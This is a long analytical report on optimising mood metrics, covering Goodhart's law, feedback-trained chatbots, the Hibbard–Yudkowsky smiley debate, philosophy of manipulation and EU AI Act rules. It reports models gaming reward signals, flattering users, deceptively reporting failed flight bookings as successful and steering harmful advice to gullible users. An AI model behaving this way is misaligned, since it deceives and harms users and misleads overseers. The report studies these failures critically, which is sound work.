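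The formula also depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes huge errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

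To see why the tail matters, suppose both variances are 1, but one action in a hundred also sets off a jokey hashtag that adds 10 to the index and does nothing for wellbeing. An action that scores 3 almost certainly did so without the hashtag and raises wellbeing by 1.5 on average, while an action that scores 10 almost certainly set off the hashtag and raises wellbeing by about zero on average. The harder the city searches for a very high score, the more likely it is to choose an action that scored well because of the hashtag.

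### Readings outside the usual range

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal form with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Storm damage predictions based on its readings will be good on ordinary days but too low in a hurricane.

A mood index has similar limits. In the imaginary city whose camera detects smiles perfectly, 50% of contented people smile. A smile rate rising towards 50% can mean that more people are contented, but contentment alone can't explain a rate of 60%. Likewise, if 60% of a town's posts are normally positive, a rise to 63% might well mean that people are happier, but a rise to 97% more likely means that they have stopped complaining where the software monitors them.

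*Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the change can be sharp and data from ordinary conditions, including the validation studies, contain no sign of it.

### When expression is cheaper than feeling

In the calculations so far, the system chooses among actions whose errors arise by chance. A system can also change the error directly. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

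The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let w be the gain in the index that comes from people feeling better, and e the gain that comes from expression alone, such as smiles that clerks have coaxed out of customers. The system maximises w + e on a fixed budget. Each kind of gain gets harder to produce the more of it there is, so the costs are quadratic:

½c_w w² + ½c_e e² = budget

The system does best when an extra pound buys the same increase in the index either way. An extra unit of w costs c_w × w at the margin and an extra unit of e costs c_e × e, so these must be equal, which gives

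w ÷ e = c_e ÷ c_w

If feeling is five times as hard to raise as expression, the system raises expression five times as much. For example, when c_w is 5, c_e is 1 and the budget is 15, the system raises feeling by w = 1 and expression by e = 5, so the index rises by 6.

If each unit of forced expression lowers people's wellbeing by 0.3 units, because pretending is tiring, then five units lower it by 1.5. Feeling better raises wellbeing by only 1, so wellbeing falls by 0.5 overall while the index rises by 6.

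The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. The budget is 15 in every row.

| Assumption | Change in index | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Forced expression costs 0.1 per unit instead of 0.3 | +6.0 | +0.5 |
| Feeling costs no more than expression | +7.7 | +2.7 |
| The sensor also registers the strain of pretending | +4.5 | −0.07 |
| The whole budget goes on feeling | +2.4 | +2.4 |

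In the basic model, wellbeing falls whenever the harm from a unit of forced expression exceeds the cost ratio c_e ÷ c_w, here 0.2. Research on surface acting suggests that pretending does some harm, but does not measure it in these units. Quadratic costs are also a fairly favourable assumption, because they guarantee that the system spends some of its budget on feeling. If the unit costs of feeling and expression were constant, the system would spend its whole budget on expression.

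A well-meaning official would want the outcome in the last row, which is the best available under the original costs. A system that maximises the index would not select it, because its score of 2.4 is well below 6.

### When other people exploit the index

Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant relate to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. Officials and employees who adjust mood scores to protect their jobs are one example. Outsiders can also exploit the way a system selects its actions.

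Suppose a city gives its events budget to whatever raises the mood index. To get some of that money, a festival promoter can offer free drinks to anyone who posts a happy photograph. The city will then fund the festivals that produce the most happy photographs, which may not be the ones people enjoy most.

Rewards can also make the underlying problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a manager who earns a bonus for improving customers' mood could let queues grow before the first mood reading and then shorten them, so customers would wait longer than without the bonus.

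### How software finds the cheap route

Festival promoters and managers take shortcuts knowingly, but a learning system can find similar ones without understanding them. Training strengthens any shortcut that happens to score well.

Meta has tested this on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the company's chatbot to get "love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on replies. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tried three weights for the heart reward and tested each resulting chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

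| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training the chatbot on users' heart reactions made it more cheerful, but also taught it to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The training therefore rewarded ending conversations early, even though this doesn't make them more pleasant. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

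The predictor had looked excellent before this training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained to win hearts. It also correctly predicted that the new chatbots would get more hearts. But the relationship between hearts and the other things that make a reply good had changed.

Meta's experiment shows a working system learning, within a single round of training, an easy way to raise a signal much like a mood reading. It doesn't show that anyone was worse off, because Meta didn't ask users how they felt, and the helpfulness scores came from a model trained on experts' judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a system could take a similar shortcut with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the system may learn to write longer answers that are no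 more informative.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

People were arguing about where this could lead long before today's chatbots. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very powerful AI safe. He thought laws for robots would always have loopholes, so he suggested first training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

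Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average. He wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. A mood index likewise goes up when unhappy people leave the platform.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the machine would pursue the signs of happiness instead of happiness itself. In a message quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he argued that either a drug he called "euphoride" or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's criterion. He later asked in a draft book chapter whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

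Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, added that Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated design. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, and people's agreement would reinforce its judgements.

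Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply with the same title, argued that intelligence was irrelevant. Mistaking a smiley for a face seems stupid only relative to what the programmers wanted, and the AI would follow its code regardless of what they wanted. While it was weak, it couldn't make smileys on a large scale, so nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake. Once it was powerful, it would give a few frowning programmers little weight against an enormous number of smiles. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design.

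Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* set out the argument about learning in more detail. Suppose the training pictures show smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats labelled negative. A rule that counts microscopic smileys as smiles fits these labels, and so does a rule that excludes them. The pictures contain no microscopic smileys, so they don't determine which rule the AI will learn. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, applied to the meaning of a word.

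He then supposed that Hibbard had a perfect recogniser, one that accepted exactly the faces Hibbard would call smiling. Even then, the AI would seem to work only while pleasing people was its one way to produce smiles. Later it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and make copies of them.

Hibbard had the stronger argument about recognition, since software that rates dozens of emotions in a portrait can presumably tell a cartoon from a face. But that doesn't answer the objection about a perfect recogniser, which would still correctly identify a forced smile as a human smile.

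By 2008, Hibbard was proposing that AI should value people's long-term life satisfaction, a much better target than smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he acknowledged that such an AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and after that he considered the smiley argument moot.

Hibbard also worked on the related problem of an AI that deceives itself by tampering with its own observations. His paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed defining an AI's goals by its model of the world instead of its observations. Such a system would gain nothing from covering the camera with a picture of smiling faces, because its model would include the picture. It could still change the real people in front of the camera if its goal rewarded that.

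Both men were arguing about machines far more powerful than anything that runs a mood index, and neither had experiments to cite. But a system doesn't need superintelligence to change people to suit the measure. It could lower their expectations, or get them to rely on it for reassurance.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary language models learn to manipulate or deceive users when trained on their feedback. They had models with safety training chat with users simulated by language models. After each conversation, the simulated user gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of the responses that earned positive feedback. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

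The models learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or turn to violence. When booking flights, they learned to report failed bookings as successful, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

In one setting, which closely matches Hibbard's concession, simulated users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the short term and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The models learned to raise their scores by leaving out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that models can learn this strategy in training.

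The models could also single out vulnerable people. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users would reward harmful advice, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to give these users harmful advice and nearly everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

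Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

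The experiments used only simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training will do if some users are like that, but not how many real users are. The 2% result makes this less of a weakness than it seems, since almost any large population probably includes a few such users.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

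The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made these changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

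Before release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. The company had rewarded the model for approval and then checked it partly by measuring approval, so a model that had learned to flatter was bound to do well. A city would make the same mistake if it trained a system on a mood index and then judged the system by the same index.

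### What studies in 2026 found

Later research complicates the claim that people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

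The preference for agreeable replies depended heavily on who judged them and how. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the answer they prefer. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. So approval isn't always a biased signal, but the casual votes, which most resemble everyday feedback, were more biased on these claims.

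Human feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before training on human preferences.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied how people respond to more and less agreeable assistants. They created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions, then tested how often each stayed accurate when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. About 400 participants then either discussed policy questions with one version or got its feedback on their e-mails.

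| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Lower for respect and satisfaction than all other versions |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher than the accurate version |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

A system that maximised satisfaction would reject the accurate version. It would have no clear reason to prefer either of the other two, although one gave in to pressure far more often. Optimising approval is therefore dangerous partly because the ratings don't reflect some large differences between versions, so other factors can determine which one is chosen.

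Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in the quality of the finished e-mails or in how often people changed their opinions. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain, rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and thought those models were less biased. If those findings hold up, approval and self-esteem can both rise while judgement gets worse.

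The evidence for the most serious harms comes from individual reports, which can't show how common those harms are. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) discusses accounts of "delusional spirals", in which users were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation.

### From single chats to whole populations

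These results apply best to systems that deal with people one at a time, such as a personalised feed or the mood-steering chatbots designed by Koch and colleagues. Such a system gets a separate reaction from each person and can learn what works on whom. It may be able to adapt without more training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

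A city with a single daily index gets only 365 readings a year, all of them affected by the news and the weather. Meta's chatbots had at least a million prompts each, and even then the 9.7% increase in hearts was only just distinguishable from chance. So little data would make it hard for the city's software to discover an obscure trick for raising the index, though obvious ones, such as removing complaints, don't take many trials to find. The software could practise on a simulation such as POSIM, but then it might learn tricks that work only on simulated people.

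Chat feedback is also a deliberate judgement of a particular reply, whereas people who post online or walk past a camera are mostly reacting to something else. This makes a mood index harder for software to manipulate through conversation, but also worse at showing people's objections, because they can't object to a policy they don't know is affecting them.

A population average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a system treats 2% of a city of one million the way Williams and colleagues' model treated its gullible users, so that 20,000 people post cheerfully while their life satisfaction falls by one point out of 10. The share of positive posts could rise by up to two percentage points, and the city's average life satisfaction would fall by 0.02 points, too little to detect in an ordinary survey.

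At scale, one mistake also reaches many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and that they all get the same default personality. With that many users, the GPT-4o update was already an intervention on a population, though nobody measured its effect on the population's mood.

### When mild optimisation helps

Organisations often get good results by optimising imperfect measures. A clinic that tries to shorten its waiting times usually does its patients some good, even though waiting time is a poor summary of health care. Optimising a mood index can likewise improve wellbeing, and the calculations above show when it does.

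A mood index is a good guide to wellbeing when the system only chooses from a list of ordinary actions and cannot affect the index's error. If the errors are normally distributed, and the scores are equally noisy or the city corrects for differences in noise, the action with the highest score also has the highest expected wellbeing. *Embedded Agency* makes a related point, that typical outcomes avoid the extremal problem and optimising too hard leads away from them. A city that compares ten improvements to its service centres, none of which involves telling people to smile, faces little risk from Goodhart's law.

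Mild optimisation can also help when a little forced expression does little harm and a lot does much more. In the basic budget model, each unit of forced expression does 0.3 units of harm however few there are, so a smaller budget only makes the loss smaller. Suppose instead that the total harm from e units of forced expression is 0.05 × e², because people hardly mind one prompt to smile but come to hate constant prompting. Raising feeling by one unit still uses five times as much of the budget as raising expression by one unit.

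| Budget | Feeling, w | Expression, e | Change in index | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| 9.6 | 0.8 | 4 | +4.8 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 5 | +6.0 | −0.25 |

Wellbeing is highest at the smallest of these budgets and declines as the budget grows, while the index keeps rising. An official who watched only the index would see steady progress and increase the budget.

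Meta's experiment loosely fits this pattern. The lower weight on hearts produced about a third of the increase in hearts that the higher weight did, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at the lower weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled, so the side effect had started well before it was obvious.

Williams and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Their simulated users rewarded it from the start, so those settings had no safe early stage. How much optimisation is safe therefore depends on which actions the system can take and what people reward, and a city can't learn either from the index.

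## Would optimising mood be acceptable if the measure were perfect?

Suppose a city could measure how every resident felt at every moment, without error. Improving their mood by fixing whatever upsets them would usually be acceptable, but it would often be wrong to do it by keeping them from hearing about the problem, even though they would feel better.

An imaginary city has 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom live in council-owned tower blocks with dangerous wiring. Tenants have posted photographs of scorched sockets, and people all over the city are angry with the council. The index is the average of how good or bad everyone feels, on a scale from 0 to 10. The council can raise it by rewiring the blocks or by persuading the local social network to show fewer posts about housing.

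### What a perfect measure would solve

A perfect measure would remove most of the problems in earlier sections. Coaxing people to smile would not raise the index unless they enjoyed it, and the strain of pretending would lower the index. People who stopped posting would still be counted. Voters could not lower the index by exaggerating their unhappiness to embarrass a government, as Frey and Gallus feared, and a repressive city would no longer look cheerful because frightened citizens hid their discontent.

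But those citizens would also lose the protection they now get from keeping quiet or using code words, because a government with a perfect sensor could find and punish every gloomy person. The rest of this section assumes that the council punishes nobody for a feeling.

### The case for raising the index

In *Happiness is Back*, the economist Richard Layard (2005) argues that happiness is the right goal for public policy. He revives the utilitarianism of the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted society to be as happy as possible. In Layard's version, each person's happiness counts equally, apart from an adjustment in favour of the least happy. He argues that people can give a reason why health is good, such as that nobody should be in pain, but can only say that happiness is self-evidently good. On this view, other things are good because of how they make people feel,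 so a perfect index would measure what ultimately matters.

Layard cares more about happiness over months and years than about passing pleasures, so the council's choice depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose quieter feeds raise the index by 0.07 points at once, but the effect wears off after a year as people hear about the wiring elsewhere. Rewiring takes two years, then raises the index by 0.05 points for the next 28. Over 30 years, the feeds add 0.07 point-years per resident (a point-year is one point for one year) and the rewiring adds 1.4, or 20 times as much. A patient utilitarian would therefore choose the rewiring, even though a council that looked only at next month's index would choose the feeds.

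Perfect readings could also help the council find people in distress early and send help. Layard's figures are over 20 years old, but they suggest that income can be a poor guide to who is suffering most. Among the unhappiest 5% of people in Britain, 40% were mentally ill and only 20% were in the poorest fifth by income, so searching the poorest fifth would have found no more of them than searching a random fifth. Only 15% of people with clinical depression saw a psychiatrist or psychologist.

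In the imaginary city, low readings from the tower blocks could prompt someone to visit before there was a fire. This is a strong argument for measuring mood but a weaker one for optimising it. The council would need readings for individual people or buildings, which a citywide average would hide, and it could send help without giving anyone the goal of raising a score.

### Whether feeling good is enough

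The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem, while they forgot that they had plugged in. If only feelings matter, people should want to spend their lives in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2014 study by Weijers in which 84% of participants refused to plug in. Many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself. Quieter feeds are a little like the machine, because they calm tenants by keeping them from learning about their own wiring.

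The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. About a third of those who refused had disregarded the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. People also tend to prefer the situation they are already in. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine, 55% chose pleasure over reality.

Another experiment replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's feelings without changing their perception of the world. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The wording of such scenarios can change the answers a great deal, but many people seem to mind losing touch with the facts more than an artificial good mood. A tenant who took the pill would still know about the wiring, whereas a quieter feed would cheer her up by leaving her ignorant of it.

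Some philosophers instead compare two lives that feel exactly the same. For example, two tenants are equally calm, but one lives in a safe flat and the other in a flat with a fire risk he never discovers. No fire ever happens. If only feelings matter, the two are equally well off. Most people would probably still prefer to be the tenant in the safe flat. A utilitarian can reply that people find it hard to set aside the risk of fire, even when they are told that no fire happens.

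Mood is also only one part of wellbeing. Adding life satisfaction and a sense of purpose would improve the council's index, but people can be satisfied with very little.

### Tenants who have got used to it

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his life because of religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen agrees that happiness is valuable but denies that this person is doing well just because he is happy. A perfect sensor would correctly record him as content.

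Suppose two of the city's tower blocks have identical wiring faults. In one, the tenants moved in last year and are furious, with an average mood of 4. In the other, most people have lived with flickering lights for 20 years, and the average is 6. If the council starts where rewiring would improve mood most, it will probably start with the newcomers, although the fire risk is the same in both blocks.

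Utilitarians can point out that comfortable people adapt too. Residents who paid higher taxes for the rewiring would soon get used to them, so adaptation doesn't much weaken the overall case for helping people who are worse off. This is a good defence of redistribution, but the long-standing tenants would still get less than their fair share of the help.

Adaptation may also be less common than critics of happiness measures suppose. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* cites a review by David Clark that found only limited evidence for it, and describes the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outsiders can mistake a reasonable trade-off for adaptation. For example, a contented tenant may have accepted a shabby flat to live near her grandchildren, and it would be condescending to treat her contentment as adaptation.

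Utilitarians have their own answer to Sen. *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* points out that John Stuart Mill distinguished contentment from happiness, which he thought consisted partly in using one's higher faculties. This distinction might explain why Sen's contented person is not truly happy, but accepting it means giving up how people feel as the measure.

In practice, the council can deal with much of the problem by sending an electrician, who would find the same fault in both blocks regardless of how the tenants felt about it.

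### When anger fits the facts

Whether anger does any good is a different question from whether it is justified. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that people who tell victims of injustice to calm down often address only the first question. Being angry about something means seeing it as wrong, not just disappointing. Anger is apt when there was a real wrong, the person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportionate. If the council ignored warnings about the wiring, the tenants' anger could easily meet these conditions.

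Srinivasan thinks apt anger can be valuable even when it makes matters worse, because it is a way of appreciating injustice, somewhat as people appreciate beauty, and of calling on others to do the same. Someone who knew about every injustice but felt nothing would be missing something, however well she behaved. Srinivasan also holds that having to choose between apt anger and improving one's situation is a further injustice, and that people can face the same unjust choice with sadness or despair. If a fire killed someone in the tower blocks, soothing the family would raise the index, but their grief would be fitting.

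The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that anger is almost never apt, because it involves a wish for revenge, and that it drives away potential allies. Srinivasan replies that an angry person may only want the wrongdoer to recognise the harm. A utilitarian can add that anger is unpleasant and is useful only if it leads someone to fix the problem.

Even on that view, the council would have a reason not to suppress the anger, because angry posts can describe what is wrong. Officials would learn from a perfect index that people were angry, but not that the sockets in a particular block were scorched. Posts also inform neighbours, journalists and voters, who can press the council to act. Once the feeds are quieter, the index will correctly show a calmer city, and officials will have less reason to check the wiring.

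Calming a feed is easier to defend when software has inflated the anger in it, as Twitter's ranking did in the study by Milli and colleagues. Undoing that effect, or removing invented reports of fires, could bring people's anger closer to what the facts justify.

### When the average hides a loss

In the examples so far, quieter feeds also calm the tenants. But the tenants could feel worse, because they still had the wiring problem and their complaints no longer reached anyone, and the index could still rise by the same 0.07 points.

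| Action | Each of 5,000 tenants | Each of 95,000 others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | +1.0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Quieter feeds | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.07 |

If the council could sustain this effect for all 30 years, the feeds would add 2.1 point-years per resident, compared with 1.4 for the rewiring. Even a patient utilitarian who looked only at the total would then choose the feeds.

Layard would give extra weight to the happiness of the least happy people, which he says rules out oppressing minorities. In this example, rewiring comes out ahead once each tenant's feelings count about 1.3 times as much as anyone else's. But in a city of a million people with the same 5,000 tenants, their feelings would have to count nearly 14 times as much. So extra weight makes it harder to justify sacrificing a minority, but doesn't rule it out when the majority is large enough.

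Layard also supports constitutional rights, which would protect the tenants more reliably. If they had a right to safe housing, the council would have to make the blocks safe whatever the index showed, though it could still use the index to decide how to do so.

### Changing feelings without people's knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but quieter feeds count as manipulation under two of the leading definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). One is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. The other is tricking people into a faulty state of mind, such as an emotion that doesn't suit their situation. Tenants would be manipulated in both senses if they were calm about dangerous wiring because someone had secretly hidden posts about it.

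Manipulation can wrong people even if it benefits them. Many philosophers think it undermines autonomy, or treats people as machines to operate instead of reasoning with them. The council could give tenants a reason to be calm by fixing the wiring and showing them the inspection report, whereas hiding the posts would calm them without giving them one.

Several philosophers think this view of manipulation is too harsh. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to make their own choices, and that they may even welcome some of it, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen argues that much of it is harmless and helps people get along. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right. The tenants arguably have a right to know about dangers in their homes, so the council's plan could be wrong even on Gibert's view.

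A platform probably couldn't justify ordering posts to improve users' moods just by arguing that some post has to come first, so no feed is neutral. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

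The council could avoid much of the objection by announcing the filter and letting people choose whether to use it. Someone who decides to see less bad news before bed is not being manipulated. An old user agreement, like the one Facebook relied on in its emotion experiment, does not give people that choice.

Software might also arrive at the filter by trial and error, without anyone intending to hide anything. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be manipulation. One suggestion is that it would count as manipulation if the designers had not taken enough care to prevent it. A council that told software to raise the index by any available means would have taken very little care.

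### How ordinary policy compares

Several of these objections also apply to policies that hardly anyone considers sinister.

| Objection | Building a park | Cutting waiting times at a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing is more than affect | Applies if the city judges the park by mood alone | Applies, since a pleasant visit can end in a wrong diagnosis |
| People adapt | Applies, since a district that never had a park may not miss one | Applies, since resigned patients seem to need less help |
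| Anger can be apt | Rarely applies | Rarely applies, since a shorter wait removes the cause of the anger |
| Averages hide losers | Applies if the park displaces poorer residents | Applies if online booking pushes back people who can't use it |
| Manipulation | Rarely applies, since people can see the park | Applies only if the clinic exaggerates the expected wait to make patients feel lucky |

The first, second and fourth objections are therefore reasons for any government to look beyond average mood, and aren't specific to mood optimisation. The objections about anger and manipulation count more heavily against quieter feeds, which change how people feel about a problem without solving it.

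Alan Strudler's account of manipulation, quoted in the encyclopedia, suggests testing whether an influence works only because people are unaware of it. A park passes, because people can enjoy the trees even if they know the city planted them to improve its mood index. If the council secretly made tenants' feeds quieter, that would probably fail, because tenants who found out what it had hidden would be angrier than before.

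A council with a perfect index could reasonably use it to decide whether to rewire the blocks floor by floor or move everyone out for a month. Under either plan, the tenants would know what was happening and their homes would end up safe. The council should not consider secretly hiding tenants' posts, however much that would raise the index.

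## What do current laws forbid, and which safeguards address the failures?

A European city could probably build a mood index from its residents' posts and set a target for it without breaking the EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject. The Act bans some emotion reading at work and in education, and it regulates other systems that read faces and voices. But its rules on emotion mainly restrict how systems detect it, and neither they nor the Brazilian, British and Chinese rules discussed here stop anyone from making a mood score a target. The city would have to protect against most of the failures through how it designs and checks its system.

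### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Such data can come from a person's face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets this definition in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

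The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data. That includes software that judges a writer's mood from keystrokes, but not software that judges mood from the words of a text. An employer could therefore use a tool such as Aware, a Slack add-on, to run sentiment analysis on staff chats without breaching the Act's ban on reading emotions at work, though data protection law would still apply.

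Under the rules, software that infers from a face that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but software that only detects a smile does not. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its presenters smile at the camera. This distinction fits the evidence that smiles are a poor guide to happiness, but it would also let an employer score staff on their smiles without claiming to know how they felt. The staff would have just as much reason to fake their smiles.

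For crowds, the guidelines distinguish measuring a place's general noise and mood from inferring individuals' emotions, for instance by looking for many angry faces. Dubai's service-centre cameras would presumably fall into the second category, because they analysed each customer's face before combining the results.

### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers job applicants and people on probation. A call centre may not track its employees' anger by webcam or voice, but it may track its customers'. A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, and if it points cameras at customers, it must take care not to assess the staff as well.

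The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. An employer can measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but can't use the readings to judge their work. General monitoring of wellbeing doesn't count as a medical reason, and neither does detecting burnout or depression among staff, so even an employer who sincerely wanted to help exhausted workers couldn't use software for this. Good intentions are a weak protection, as the case of the healthcare aide's colleague shows. Her employer told her to improve or quit after software detected her low mood. An anonymous questionnaire could find the same problem with less risk to any one person.

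Some cases are hard to classify. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so MetLife's software might be legal when it shows a coffee cup to agents who sound tired. The same software would probably be illegal if it labelled them as bored.

### Other emotion readers and the new dates

Reading emotions from faces or voices is generally legal outside work and education, but it counts as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and public bodies that use them will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Draft guidelines would also treat smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

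The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed these requirements. It did not change the definition of emotion recognition, the ban or the duty to inform people.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
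| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

The transition rules extend the delay for systems already on the market. A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, and a vendor that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A city could install mood cameras in November 2027 and run them for more than two and a half years before the requirements applied, while a shopping centre could run the same cameras indefinitely if their design didn't change significantly.

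The Omnibus also lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as happens in a mood loop. Processing this data could help a developer discover that its software rates some groups' faces as angrier than others'. The provision doesn't address whether raising the score benefits anyone. Likewise, a camera that detected smiles perfectly could probably meet the high-risk requirements even if its owner chose warmer greetings over shorter queues.

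### Telling people that a camera is reading them

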